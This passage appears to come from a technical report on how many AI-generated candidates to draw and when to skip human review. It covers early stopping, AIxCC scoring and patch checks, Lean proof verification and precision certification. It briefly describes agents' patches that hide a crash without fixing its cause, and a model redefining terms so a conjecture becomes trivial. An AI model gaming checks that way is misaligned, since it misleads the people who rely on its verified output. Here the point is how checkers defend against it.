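| Highest score with BEACON | 32.8% (15.8) | 54.0% (6.5) | 94.8% (5.0) |

BEACON used 51%, 80% and 84% fewer candidates than the fixed batch and lost about one percentage point of accuracy. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to open-ended instructions with GPT-4's, it used 55–88% fewer candidates and lost 1.2 to 2.5 points.

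These savings are larger than those Kalayci and colleagues reported, partly because the baseline is easier to beat. Many of the questions probably needed fewer than 32 candidates, so a smaller fixed batch would also have saved a lot with little loss of accuracy. Wan and colleagues therefore also adjusted the penalty for each extra candidate so that BEACON generated as many candidates on average as the fixed batch. BEACON was still more accurate, which is better evidence for the stopping rule itself.

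*LAND* (Jacobson et al., 2026) learns typical score distributions from other prompts before it starts on a new one. It stops generating when the expected improvement falls below a threshold, which the operator sets to produce a chosen average number of draws.

### The price of waiting

A fixed batch can run in parallel, but a system that decides after every candidate has to generate candidates one at a time. If each takes five seconds, the search in the worked example takes 50 seconds on average, and one search in seven takes more than a minute and a half. A batch of 19 could finish in little more than five seconds on a server with enough free capacity. Stopping at the threshold therefore uses about half the computation of the batch, but the user waits about ten times as long.

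The delay from drawing candidates one at a time matters little for work that runs overnight, such as producing training data. A system with thousands of tasks can also keep its hardware busy by drawing one candidate for each task in turn. When a user is waiting for one answer, drawing in small batches shortens the wait but produces more candidates, because the system can stop only at the end of a batch. Wan and colleagues tested this with BEACON and Llama 3.2. Batches of four were 2.3 times as fast and raised the average number of candidates from 15.8 to 17.2. Batches of eight were 2.9 times as fast and averaged 19.4 candidates, but used 65% more memory.

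Jacobson and colleagues limit the search to two batches and include waiting time in the price. The system draws a first batch, records the best score and how long the batch took, and then decides whether to draw a second batch and how large to make it. If the best candidate so far is at percentile u (as a fraction of 1), a second batch of N candidates is expected to improve it by

N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1).

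Suppose the first batch reached u = 0.80 and we again subtract 0.005 for each draw. The second batch with the highest expected net gain has 11 candidates. Its expected gain is 0.122, which leaves 0.067 after subtracting 0.055 for the draws. If we also subtract 0.01 for each second of waiting, the second batch is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 6.7 seconds.

How long the first batch takes helps predict how long the second will take, because a busy server or a long prompt slows down both. The system is therefore less likely to continue after a slow first batch. It can do this by timing the first batch, without any information about the server's load.

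Jacobson and colleagues simulated this method with stored scores from four models, three reward models and two sets of prompts. They sampled waiting times from a distribution with a mean base time of five seconds. The next table shows how much the method saved compared with a fixed batch of 40 that reached the same average percentile. The savings include computation and waiting, with each second of waiting counted as 10 or 100 draws.

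| Time a batch takes | Price of one second | Saving, ignoring measured time | Saving, using measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every size | 10 draws | −0.3% | 0.5% |
| Same for every size | 100 draws | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Partly proportional to size | 10 draws | −0.5% | 2.6% |
| Partly proportional to size | 100 draws | −0.1% | 2.6% |
| Proportional to size | 10 draws | 10.3% | 14.0% |
| Proportional to size | 100 draws | 9.9% | 28.2% |

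If waiting carries no penalty, the two-batch method saves 10.1%. It would save 25.0% with the exact percentile of its best candidate instead of an estimate, and drawing one candidate at a time with exact percentiles would save 48.75%. Batching and estimation therefore eliminate most of the theoretical saving.

Once waiting time is counted, stopping early has little advantage left unless larger batches take much longer. Using the measured time helps most when the server is so full that it has to process candidates one after another. When the server has spare capacity and a user is waiting, it is hard to improve on a well-chosen fixed batch. The simulation gave the method the correct formula for predicting the second batch's time from the first, but a real operator would have to estimate that formula from server records.

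### Stopping when the answers agree

A majority vote can also stop early, without scores. Adaptive-Consistency, a 2023 method, uses the answers so far to estimate how often the model gives each one. It stops when the answer with the most votes is very likely to be the model's most common answer.

A simplified version of the test has two competing answers and treats every split between them as equally likely before the first draw. After three matching answers, the probability that the leader is really the more common one is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or 94%. After four it is 97%. If the required confidence is 95%, the vote therefore stops at 4–0, 6–1, 8–2 or 9–3, depending on the number of dissenting answers. Voting ends after a few draws on easy questions but continues until the budget runs out on contested ones.

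In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, Adaptive-Consistency used 65–76% fewer candidates than a vote among 16. Its accuracy was 0.7 points lower for Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5-7B, and 1.8 points higher for Grok-3-mini. The increase is probably due to chance, since there is no obvious reason why stopping a vote early would improve accuracy. RASC, a newer method, also accounts for the quality of the written reasoning. It used 7–8% fewer candidates than Adaptive-Consistency at about the same accuracy, so most of the saving came from counting answers.

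Early-Stopping Self-Consistency, from 2024, also stops a vote early based on agreement. How such a test handles close contests depends on how strict it is. Suppose a system draws five answers at a time and stops when all five match. If the model gives one answer 90% of the time, a group of five agrees on it 59% of the time, so the system usually stops soon. But if the model gives the correct answer 60% of the time and a particular wrong one 40% of the time, a group agrees on the correct answer only 7.8% of the time and on the wrong one 1.0% of the time. Without a limit on draws, the system then draws 57 answers on average and ends on the wrong one 12% of the time, while a plain vote among 57 answers would be wrong only about 6% of the time. A unanimous group is therefore a good reason to stop if it appears early, but a system that reaches its tenth group without one should take a plain vote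 among all its answers.

Certaindex, a 2025 technique that Jacobson and colleagues describe, extends this kind of stopping to other methods that use extra computation, such as searching a tree of partial solutions. It measures reasoning progress with a signal designed for each method and stops at a fixed threshold. The operator sets the threshold by measuring accuracy on a validation set, and must reset it for every combination of method and dataset.

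Agreement tests can select a wrong answer, just as the full vote can. If the model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, its first four answers will all be that answer 66% of the time, and the test will then stop with 97% confidence. These tests therefore save as many samples on questions the model consistently gets wrong as on those it consistently gets right.

### Abandoning a candidate midway

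The methods so far finish every candidate before deciding what to do next. Reasoning models can write tens of thousands of words for one candidate, so stopping a bad one early can save as much computation as generating fewer candidates.

The methods differ in the signal they use. Speculative Rejection (2024) scores unfinished candidates with the reward model and drops those whose projected final scores are low. ST-BoN (2025) compares the model's internal states early in each candidate and completes only the candidate that agrees most with the others. DeepConf (2025) tracks the model's confidence in the words it is generating and stops a line of reasoning when confidence falls too low. DEER instead ends the reasoning of a single candidate early and moves on to the answer. LASER (2026) extends DEER with a threshold that falls when a server is handling many requests, so the model reasons less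 at busy times.

Whether such a method saves computation depends on how well its signal separates good candidates from bad ones when the system decides which to stop. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates would turn out correct, and the system checks each after a quarter of its length. With a useful signal, it might keep 90% of the correct candidates and 40% of the wrong ones. It would then complete 45 candidates and abandon 55, using as much computation as generating 58.75 complete candidates. Nine of the completed candidates would be correct, so each correct one would take the computation of about 6.5 complete candidates, compared with 10 without the check.

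If the signal is useless and drops 55% of both correct and incorrect candidates, the total computation is the same but only 4.5 correct candidates survive. Each now takes 13 units of computation, so the check has increased the computation per correct candidate by 31% while appearing to save 41% overall. An operator who measures only the number of words generated can't tell the two cases apart. To find out, the operator can let a labelled sample of candidates run to the end and record which ones the check would have abandoned.

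Even a useful signal can do harm if it drops correct candidates on tasks where few candidates are correct. Correct reasoning about a hard problem may contain doubts and corrections, which lower the model's confidence, while a familiar mistake may read smoothly throughout. The labelled sample should therefore include hard tasks, and the results for those tasks should be reported separately.

### How false positives end the search

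All of these methods stop because of a score, a level of agreement or a confidence signal. A wrong candidate with a high enough score also ends the search, so the system never generates later candidates that might have been better.

Stopping at a threshold works like the pass-or-fail rule, so with unlimited draws the success rate on a task is the precision of the scores above the threshold. A higher threshold usually improves precision, but not if the verifier's highest scores are unreliable. In the earlier four-bin example, a system that stops at either of the two highest bins makes an average of 20 draws and is right 60% of the time, while one that stops only at the highest bin makes an average of 100 draws and is right 10% of the time.

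Weitzman's formula can lead an operator in this direction. When computation becomes cheaper, the formula raises the threshold, and the average score of the submitted candidates rises with it. In this example, the system would then spend five times as much and be right one sixth as often, and the operator could not detect the problem from the scores.

One result from Wan and colleagues may be a mild case of this. With Llama 3.2 and a smaller reward model, the highest-scored answer in a batch of 32 was correct 31.0% of the time. BEACON used half as many candidates and was correct 32.0% of the time, although its answers had a lower average score. The difference could be due to chance, but it shows that a higher score doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their proof of optimal stopping assumes accurate reward scores.

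Early stopping can also lead a system to submit wrong answers on tasks the model can't solve. Percentiles compare a candidate only with others from the same model on the same task, so a system that stops at the 90th percentile will still submit a candidate when every candidate is wrong. An absolute threshold helps only if the system also limits the number of draws and abstains when it reaches the limit, since otherwise a wrong candidate will eventually pass. BEACON limits the draws but always submits its highest-scored candidate.

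### Fixing the budget from a labelled pilot

An operator can avoid relying on unverified scores by running a pilot first. The system generates candidates for a sample of tasks, and people or a trusted checker label each candidate as correct or wrong. The operator uses the labels to measure how accuracy, not just the score, changes with the number of candidates, then chooses one plan and applies it to all later tasks.

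Iyengar developed a planner called SPLIT for this purpose. It has four inputs:

- a pilot with typically 8 to 64 candidates per task, including the correctness labels and the verifier's verdicts or scores
- the price of a candidate from each available model and of each call to the verifier
- the budget per task
- a list of possible plans, which may differ in the models they use, the number of verifier calls per candidate and the acceptance threshold

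SPLIT uses the pilot to estimate how solve rates vary between tasks, how often different models fail on the same tasks, and how often the verifier accepts correct and wrong candidates. It then uses the success formula for the chosen selection rule to predict each plan's result, and picks the plan with the best prediction. For example, if the budget is 64 units and each candidate and each verifier call uses one, the system can check 32 candidates once each or 6 candidates nine times each. SPLIT compares such options without running each one on new tasks.

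Iyengar calibrated the planner on half of the tasks in each dataset and tested it on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points each choice fell short of the best plan in hindsight. The fixed rules included always using the strongest model, always using the model with the highest accuracy per unit of cost, and always accepting scores above 0.5.

| Tasks and verifier | SPLIT | Best fixed rule | Worst fixed rule |
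|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated verifier | 0.54 | 11.95 | 19.81 |
| CodeContests, simulated verifier | 0.82 | 0.78 | 5.31 |
| CodeContests, public tests | 0.62 | 0.94 | 3.74 |
| MATH-500, language-model judges | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.69 |
| GPQA, language-model judges | 0.02 | 1.20 | 3.84 |
| SWE-bench Verified, patch verifier | 0.33 | 2.62 | 3.58 |

SPLIT came within 0.02 to 0.82 points of the best plan in every case, while each fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. But a fixed rule was slightly better than SPLIT in two of the six settings, and some of the largest differences have a simple explanation. On MATH, the strongest model used about eight times as much of the budget per candidate as the small one. The smallest budgets were therefore too small for even one candidate from the strongest model, so always using it produced no answers, a problem most operators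 would notice without a planner. With the same budgets, SPLIT drew three candidates from the small model and solved 36% of the problems.

The planner chooses well even when its predictions are poor, because it only has to rank the plans correctly. On MATH, its largest prediction error averaged 11.1 points, but most of the error was the same for every plan and so didn't affect the ranking.

The choice of statistical model can matter more. On SWE-bench Verified, SPLIT lost 0.33 points when the verifier's error rates could vary between issues, but 2.36 when they were the same for all issues. Choosing between the two versions automatically lost 0.56 points, a fairer estimate of the loss for an operator who doesn't know in advance which version suits the data.

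Most of the work in using the method is labelling. A pilot with 70 tasks and 32 candidates each requires 2,240 labels, which is easy if a full test suite can provide them but slow if experts must read every candidate. The pilot also has to resemble the later work. When Iyengar tried to forecast the coverage of newer software agents from a small pilot of the oldest ones, the forecasts from every method were far too low. SPLIT also assumes that candidates for the same task are independent, does not account for the time saved by generating in parallel, and treats a wrong submission as no worse than an abstention.

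A fixed plan can't react to what happens on a particular task, but an operator can combine it with early stopping. Under the pass-or-fail rule, stopping at the first accepted candidate loses nothing. In Iyengar's simulation on CodeContests, with the public tests as the verifier, stopping each task at its first accepted program used 5–25% less of the budget with almost the same success rate. Using the saved budget on tasks still unsolved, and choosing the most promising model for each new draw, raised the success rate by 0.56 points on average. The result was about as good as the best fixed plan chosen in hindsight.

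The gain is small because the models never solve most CodeContests problems. The tests rarely accept wrong programs, so moving the budget to unsolved tasks was safe. If the tests were more lenient, the extra draws would be riskier, because they go to hard tasks, where a program that passes is most likely to be wrong. Iyengar's method for reallocating the budget does not account for this risk, so an operator with an unreliable verifier should count the additional wrong submissions before adopting it.

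## Submitting without human review: the AI Cyber Challenge and machine-checked proofs

Stopping early saves computation, but the time a person spends reviewing the chosen candidate before anyone uses it is often a larger burden. An operator can skip this review if accepted candidates are correct often enough. The required accuracy depends on how much harm a wrong submission does.

### Break-even precision

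As the discussion of retry limits showed, if a correct submission is worth 1 and a wrong one −c, submitting pays when the probability of correctness, q, is above c/(1 + c). If a correct submission instead brings a benefit B and a wrong one does harm C, then c = C/B and the condition becomes

q > C/(B + C).

The right-hand side is the break-even precision. It is 1% if a wrong submission does a hundredth as much harm as a correct one does good, and 99% if it does 99 times as much.

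B and C stand for the difference that this one submission makes, not for averages. If an earlier submission has already repaired a flaw, a second fix has no benefit and isn't worth submitting, even if it is certain to work. The rule considers only two options, submitting and abstaining, and the cutoffs change if the operator can pay a person to review the output first.

### Points and penalties in the AI Cyber Challenge

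The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In its 2025 final, seven automated systems spent about 143 hours finding and repairing security flaws in open-source software. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to the runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025). Teams lost access to their systems when the round opened, so they had to program their submission policies in advance. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the organisers planted 63 flaws, of which the systems found 54 and patched 43.

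DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets out the points for four kinds of submission.

| Submission | If correct | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Input that makes the program crash, proving that a flaw exists | up to 2 | 0 |
| Patch that repairs a flaw | up to 6 | 0 |
| Verdict on whether a report of a possible flaw is true | up to 1 | 0 |
| Bundle linking a crash input, a patch or a report that concern the same flaw | up to 7 | down to −4 |

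Only a wrong bundle lost points directly. But every kind of wrong submission also lowered an accuracy multiplier, which applied to all the points a team earned on that piece of software, called a challenge. If r is the share of accurate submissions on the challenge, the multiplier is

1 − (1 − r)^4.

The accuracy multiplier is 0.9999 at 90% accuracy, 0.94 at 50% and 0.59 at 20%. A team that was wrong half the time therefore lost only about 6% of its points.

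Suppose a system finds one flaw and immediately submits a crash input, a working patch and a correct bundle. These three accurate submissions earn 12 points. The table shows what happens if it then submits wrong patches on the same challenge.

| Wrong patches | Accuracy, r | Multiplier | Score | Lost to the latest wrong patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 12.00 | – |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.996 | 11.95 | 0.05 |
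| 2 | 0.60 | 0.974 | 11.69 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.938 | 11.25 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.802 | 9.63 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 0.20 | 0.590 | 7.08 | 0.34 |

Submitting the first doubtful patch risks 0.05 points for a possible gain of 6, so it is worthwhile if the patch has even a 1% chance of repairing a second flaw. The required chance rises after several mistakes, but in this example it never exceeds about 8%.

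The loss stays small on larger challenges too. Differentiating the multiplier shows that one more wrong submission lowers the score by about 4r²(1 − r)³ times the average points per accurate submission. That factor peaks at 14%, when 40% of submissions are accurate, so a team could lose a lot only by making many mistakes.

Guessing worked well when teams judged whether reports were true, a task in which mistakes carried little penalty. The organisers sent out 13 reports, eight true and five false. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest based on its database and the teams' code, describes two opposite policies. The team 42-b3yond-6ug had a language model judge all 13 reports. The team got ten right and earned 9.7 points, more than any other team. Trail of Bits answered only if a crash it had found matched the report, and got one correct answer and 1.0 point.

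### Why bundles needed better evidence

A bundle containing a crash input and a patch earned half their combined points if the patch stopped that crash. If both were valid but were for different flaws, the team lost the same amount, up to 4 points. To break even, a team therefore needed about 50% of its bundles to be correct, or slightly more because a wrong bundle also lowered the multiplier.

Adding a report to a bundle required more confidence. A correct bundle of a crash input and a patch was worth up to 4 points. Linking it to the right report raised the score to 7, while linking it to the wrong one lowered it to −4. The system stood to gain 3 points or lose 8, so it needed to be at least 73% sure of the link.

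A bundle with a failed patch lost fewer points, at most 1, because the patch was worth nothing and only the crash input counted towards the loss. Zhang and colleagues found that 91 of the 99 bundles were correct. Of the eight wrong ones, seven contained a failed patch and one linked items that didn't belong together.

Most teams got their links from work they had already done. When a system writes a patch to stop a particular crash, the patch is already linked to that crash, and 79 of 85 such pairs were correct. Only one of the three bundles that linked a patch to a report without a crash input was correct.

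### Checks before submission

All seven systems rebuilt the software with each patch and reran at least one crash input to see whether the crash was gone. Six also ran the project's own tests. The organisers didn't penalise a patch that built but failed functional tests, because developers normally revise a patch after automatic tests reject it.

A flaw can cause crashes in several ways, and DARPA awarded points for a patch only if it stopped every known crash from that flaw, including those that rival teams had submitted. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out that a team could use its own crash inputs to defeat other teams' patches. Shellphish therefore tested each patch against up to 20 crash inputs per flaw, and Theori against all it had, while Lacrosse used only one.

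Some teams added checks for patches that hide a crash without repairing its cause:

- Team Atlanta had a language model judge whether a patch addressed the cause and followed the planned repair.
- Shellphish had a language model look for superficial fixes and side effects. It also spent five minutes bombarding the patched program with automatically varied inputs, a method called fuzzing.
- FuzzingBrain used a language-model judge and 25 seconds of fuzzing, but only for patches that had no crash input to test them.

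Teams were also penalised for duplicates. If two patches from one team repaired the same flaw, the organisers normally credited one and counted the other as inaccurate. Four teams therefore looked for the smallest set of patches that stopped all their known crashes. Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* describes how the company's system grouped crashes that occurred at similar points in the code or were stopped by the same patch. When a new crash showed that two groups belonged together, the system merged them and rebuilt the bundles.

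Four teams withheld every patch for which they had no crash input. Theori, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse were willing to submit some of these patches, because a flaw can be obvious in the code but hard to trigger. They limited the number and delayed submitting them. Theori also required its system to have succeeded first with patches for demonstrated crashes. This requirement is a sensible substitute for testing the patch, since earlier successes are evidence that the system's patches tend to work.

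### The price of delay

The points for a crash input, patch or verdict also depended on when it arrived. The time multiplier was

0.5 + (time remaining)/(2 × total time),

so it fell steadily from 1 at the start to 0.5 at the deadline. Systems had 12 hours to examine a whole program and six hours to examine a recent change to one. The next table shows the multiplier at the earliest time each team's policy allowed.

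| Policy | 6-hour challenge | 12-hour challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Shellphish: all patches after at least 60 minutes | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Theori: patches without a crash input after at least 45 minutes | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| FuzzingBrain: patches without a crash input at half-time | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Lacrosse: patches without a crash input 30 minutes before the deadline | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Waiting is useful only if the system might find new evidence about the patch. Suppose a patch has a 30% chance of being correct, and the system has a 50% chance of finding a crash input within 45 minutes that shows whether the patch works. On a six-hour challenge, waiting that long reduces the value of a correct patch from 6 points to 5.63, so the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.37 = 0.11 points. Waiting also has a 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 chance of preventing a wrong submission. It is therefore worthwhile if a wrong patch would lower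 the score by more than about 0.32 points.

In the earlier table, the first two wrong patches on a challenge lowered the score by less than a short delay did, and the third lowered it by more. A short delay was therefore worthwhile mainly for a system that had already made mistakes on that challenge. Waiting until just before the deadline gave up almost half the value of every correct patch.

Bundles had no time multiplier of their own, and teams could change or delete them without penalty until the deadline. Teams therefore had little reason to commit to a doubtful link early.

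### How Theori lost second place

Zhang and colleagues report the following results. "Accurate" is the share of counted patches that the organisers credited, so a low figure may partly reflect duplicates.

| Team | Patches counted | Accurate | Points lost to accuracy multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 84% | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 79% | 0.6 | 219.4 |
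| Theori | 63 | 32% | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| FuzzingBrain | 60 | 23% | 13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 11 | 100% | 0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 75% | 0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 33% | 1.1 | 9.6 |

Theori was 7.0 points ahead of Trail of Bits before the accuracy multiplier and 8.7 points behind after it. That put Theori in third place, with a prize of $1.5 million instead of $3 million. Accuracy did not decide the whole ranking, however. Both teams' systems stopped working partway through, and Team Atlanta gained most of its lead because its system kept running.

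The break-even rule suggests that Theori should have held back only patches with less than about a 5% chance of success. Its 20 accurate patches earned about 5 points each, while its 43 inaccurate patches and 21 crash inputs that didn't work lost it an average of about a quarter of a point each. Of the patches Theori submitted, 32% succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues found that the failures came in bursts on one or two challenges, probably because the system generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. A tenth attempt at one flaw offers much less potential gain than a first attempt at another, even if both patches look equally plausible. A cap on patches per flaw would have targeted those bursts. FuzzingBrain did limit its submissions, but its accuracy was even lower. Its paper, *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*, lists a maximum of five patches based on crash inputs.

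Submitting patches without crash inputs may even have raised Theori's score. Team Atlanta credits Theori with three correct patches of this kind. If submitted after 45 minutes, they would have been worth about 17 points before the accuracy multiplier, slightly more than Theori's total penalty.

The points also understated the harm of errors near the end of the contest. Prizes depended on rank, so for a team with a narrow lead, losing one more point could cost $1.5 million. An operator therefore has to base B and C on final consequences, such as prize money, rather than on an intermediate score, such as contest points.

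### Patches that passed every automatic check

Wrong patches can do far more harm outside the contest than the accuracy multiplier implied. Zhang and colleagues later ran two simpler agents on the contest's flaws to see how often automatic checks miss wrong patches. The agents were Claude Code, a general coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a basic agent specialised in security patches. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and received a crash input for each flaw. Neither had competed as a standalone system.

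Two reviewers independently examined the patches that built, stopped the crash and passed the functional tests. They rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%). The automatic checks therefore had a precision of 62% and 54%, not much better than the SWE-bench tests had when METR compared them with maintainers' decisions.

Some rejected patches treated the symptom, for example by setting an arbitrary limit on repetitions instead of correcting a loop that could run forever. Others changed what the program did. One stopped an archive from writing files outside its folder by rewriting links that it should only have checked. Another stopped a crash by removing an instruction that released memory, which caused a leak.

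At these precisions, submitting Claude Code's patches without review has a positive expected value only if a wrong patch does less than 1.65 times as much harm as a correct one does good. For MultiRetrieval, the limit is 1.19 times. A maintainer who would have to find a subtle new bug in working software may well put the ratio above both limits.

The rejection rates apply to these two agents, not to the seven contest systems. Most of those systems had higher accuracy under the contest's rules, but the rules measured something different because they penalised duplicates and ignored patches that failed functional tests. Newer models may also do better. Still, the experiment shows why operators are tempted to skip review, since the model calls cost about $340 while checking the patches by hand took two person-weeks.

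### Formal proofs as submissions

A proof checker comes much closer to justifying submission without review. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean. If the checking program, Comparator, accepts the proof, the conjecture counts as resolved, and nobody has to read the argument first.

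Comparator receives a trusted copy of the conjecture and the model's submission, and works as follows:

1. It compiles both in an isolated environment, so that code hidden in the submission can't alter the verdict.
2. It checks that the submission proves exactly the same statement and leaves all the definitions behind it unchanged. Otherwise a model could redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial.
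3. It checks that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out assuming the result or leaving a gap marked as unfinished.
4. It runs the whole proof again through Lean's kernel, the small core program that verifies each logical step.

The operator still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment. If all three work, precision is 100% even when the model rarely succeeds. This meets the break-even condition for any finite harm and removes the reason to limit attempts on hard tasks.

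This matters because few attempts succeeded. With one attempt per conjecture and a budget of $300 each, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and four other models resolved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five. Another 172 attempts, on 56 conjectures, all failed. If each had produced one wrong proof, a verifier with a false positive rate of 5% would have accepted about nine of them. By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

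The checker's precision comes with lower recall, because a model may find a correct argument but fail to express it in Lean, especially if the argument relies on known results not yet in Lean's library. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that scores may therefore substantially understate a model's mathematical ability.

### When the formal statement is wrong

Comparator can verify that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the original question. Contributors to an open library maintained by Google DeepMind had already written 50 of the 68 statements. An automatic system translated the other 18, and Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, compared each with the original. This moves human review to an earlier stage and reduces the work, because a statement needs to be checked only once rather than each time someone attempts a proof.

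A proof can pass this check even if the problem's wording is ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. One problem used the word "density", which has several mathematical meanings. The agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and a third version is still open. The proofs were valid, but they didn't give a single answer to the question. The agent resolved nine statements from seven problems, but only four of those problems were unambiguously solved.

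Even if few statements are faulty, they can account for a large share of apparent successes. Suppose 2% of the statements contain a mistake that makes them easy, so the model always proves them, and it proves 3% of the others. In 1,000 tasks, it would prove 20 faulty statements and about 29 faithful ones, so about 40% of its successes would be proofs of faulty statements. Catching these takes fairly little work, because a person can reread the statement whenever the checker accepts a proof, without following the proof itself.

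### Certifying precision before removing review

Most verifiers can't guarantee zero false positives, so an operator has to estimate precision from examples. The most direct way is to take a random sample of the candidates the system would have submitted and have people label each one correct or wrong. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, so rejected candidates don't need labels.

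Suppose the sample contains n independent cases and no errors. If the true error rate were e, this would happen with probability (1 − e)^n. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that probability is 5%:

(1 − e)^n = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 300 cases and no errors, the operator can claim an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

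Under the break-even rule, the highest acceptable error rate is B/(B + C), so the sample must contain about 3(1 + C/B) labeled cases.

| Harm divided by benefit, C/B | Break-even precision | Cases needed, with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 4 | 80% | 14 |
| 19 | 95% | 59 |
| 99 | 99% | 299 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 2,995 |

All 11 of Shellphish's counted patches were accurate, but the sample is too small to show that its error rate is low. Even if the 11 were independent cases, the upper bound on the error rate would be 24%. Zhang and colleagues also decline to conclude that Shellphish had solved the problem of wrong patches, partly because it may have patched easier flaws.

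A good system can also fail the test. If the true error rate is 0.5%, there is only a 22% chance of finding no errors in 300 cases. With one error, the operator would need about 470 cases to support the same 1% bound, and with two, about 630. The operator has to fix the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps adding cases until the system passes will sometimes certify one that doesn't qualify.

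The labels must come from a stricter check than the verifier. In Zhang and colleagues' study, reviewers found an error rate of 38% among the 53 Claude Code patches that automatic tests had accepted. Labelling those patches with the same tests would have shown no errors and put the upper bound at about 5.5%. The cases also have to be independent. Three hundred patches from three projects may repeat a few mistakes many times, and the bound would then be far too low.

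The certificate becomes invalid if the tasks change or a different model generates the candidates, since precision depends on both. An operator can watch for this by continuing to label a random sample of submissions. If the error rate rises to 5%, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error.

Choosing the threshold on the same cases used to certify it also invalidates the bound. Suppose an operator tries 20 filters, each with a 3% error rate among the cases it accepts, and checks 100 accepted cases for each. Any one filter has about a 5% chance of showing no errors. If the results are independent, there is a 62% chance that at least one filter will show none, and the operator would wrongly certify that filter as having an error rate below 3%. Choosing the threshold on one set of cases and certifying it on another avoids this problem.

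Rare but very harmful errors are the hardest case. If one submission in 10,000 causes a disaster, a sample of 300 has a 97% chance of containing none. The sample can put an upper limit on the error rate, but it doesn't show how bad the worst errors are. If a disaster does 50,000 times as much harm as a correct submission does good, the expected harm from disasters is five times the expected benefit, even though 99.99% of submissions are correct. Showing that disasters are rare enough would take about 150,000 labelled cases. An operator should keep human review, or first make wrong submissions easy to reverse so that they do less harm.

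## Score bands that decide how many people look: mammography screening

An operator who can't justify submitting every candidate automatically can use threshold triage, which sends only the candidates with middling scores to a person. A randomised trial tested a form of this triage in breast cancer screening. The AI in the trial scored mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and didn't generate anything, but its score similarly determined how much human attention each case got.

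### Deriving the bands from costs

As in the two-way break-even rule, let q be the probability that a candidate is correct, B the benefit of a correct submission and C the harm of a wrong one. The operator can now also pay h for a reviewer who always recognises whether a candidate is correct and submits only the correct ones. The three options have these expected values:

- submit without review: qB − (1 − q)C
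- review: qB − h
- discard: 0

Reviewing an output is better than discarding it if qB is greater than h, which means q > h/B. Reviewing is better than submitting the output without review if the harm that review prevents, (1 − q)C, is greater than h, which means q < 1 − h/C. The operator should therefore discard outputs with q below h/B, submit those with q above 1 − h/C without review, and review those in between.

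With B = 100, C = 400 and h = 10, the review band runs from 0.10 to 0.975.

| Probability correct, q | Submit unread | Review | Discard | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −375 | −5 | 0 | Discard |
| 0.50 | −150 | 40 | 0 | Review |
| 0.90 | 50 | 80 | 0 | Review |
| 0.99 | 95 | 89 | 0 | Submit unread |

The harm C affects only the upper cutoff, because a reliable reviewer stops every wrong candidate. If C were 4,000, the upper cutoff would rise to 0.9975 and the lower one would stay at 0.10. Raising the review cost h narrows the band from both sides. At h = 80 the two cutoffs meet at 0.80, the two-way break-even precision, and review is no longer worth its cost at any score.

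C. K. Chow worked out the general principle in 1957 and 1970 for machines that read printed characters and can refer a character to a person instead of classifying it. Chow's reject rule is to refer the character when the probability that the best guess is wrong exceeds the penalty for a referral divided by the penalty for an error. The upper cutoff above is the same rule, with h as the penalty for a referral and C as the penalty for an error. The lower cutoff applies the rule to the opposite error, discarding a correct candidate, which loses B.

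Real reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer approves a share t of correct candidates and a share f of wrong ones, review is worth qtB − (1 − q)fC − h, and the cutoffs become

lower = (h + fC)/(tB + fC)

upper = ((1 − f)C − h)/((1 − f)C + (1 − t)B).

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the band shrinks from 0.10–0.975 to about 0.38–0.95, with most of the change at the lower end. When only one candidate in five is correct, the reviewer sees so many wrong ones that the harm from approving a tenth of them outweighs the benefit of approving the correct ones.

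The cutoffs also assume that the scores are calibrated. If only 90% of the candidates with a score of 0.98 are correct, the system submits them without review for an average value of 50, when review would have yielded an average of 80. An operator can avoid this by labelling a sample from each score range and using the observed share of correct candidates instead of the score. Another assumption is that people have time to review every case in the band. When review capacity is fixed, the operator has to choose which of those cases to review.

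### How the Swedish trial divided the reading

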